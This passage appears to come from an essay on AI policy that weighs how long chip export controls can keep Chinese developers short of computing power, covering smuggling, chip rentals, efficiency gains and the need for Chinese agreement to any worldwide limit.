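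A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expects China to remain well behind in 2027 but sees a serious chance that it will overtake the United States after 2030, when it might have its own EUV machines and American companies might be short of electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) likewise think that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Plentiful power makes inefficient chips less of a handicap, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

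Better methods also reduce the advantage of having more computing power. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. A developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power, which is the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2, could then match the leader's present model in about 2.4 years without stealing or distilling anything. The leader would have a better model by then, unless an agreement had slowed it down. But if the present model is already dangerous, the controls can gain only about 2.4 years before another developer matches it.

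Enforcement is also incomplete. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. When the United States cracked down on smuggling in 2025, Chinese developers turned to renting chips abroad. Now that the United States is restricting rentals, they may use intermediaries to hide who the customer is.

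Export controls also don't limit the number of developers in the United States. To enforce an American limit through chips, the government would also have to track the computing power that cloud companies rent to American customers, and block large rentals to anyone without permission to train frontier models. A worldwide limit would require China to accept the same inspections.

The two cases mostly concern different years, so they conflict less than they seem to. The production figures are strong evidence that controls can keep Chinese developers short of computing power until at least 2028, but the outlook after 2030 is much less certain. China's four developers already exist, so controls are more likely to hold them back than to remove them. A limit that depended on chips would therefore need China's agreement before the shortage ended.
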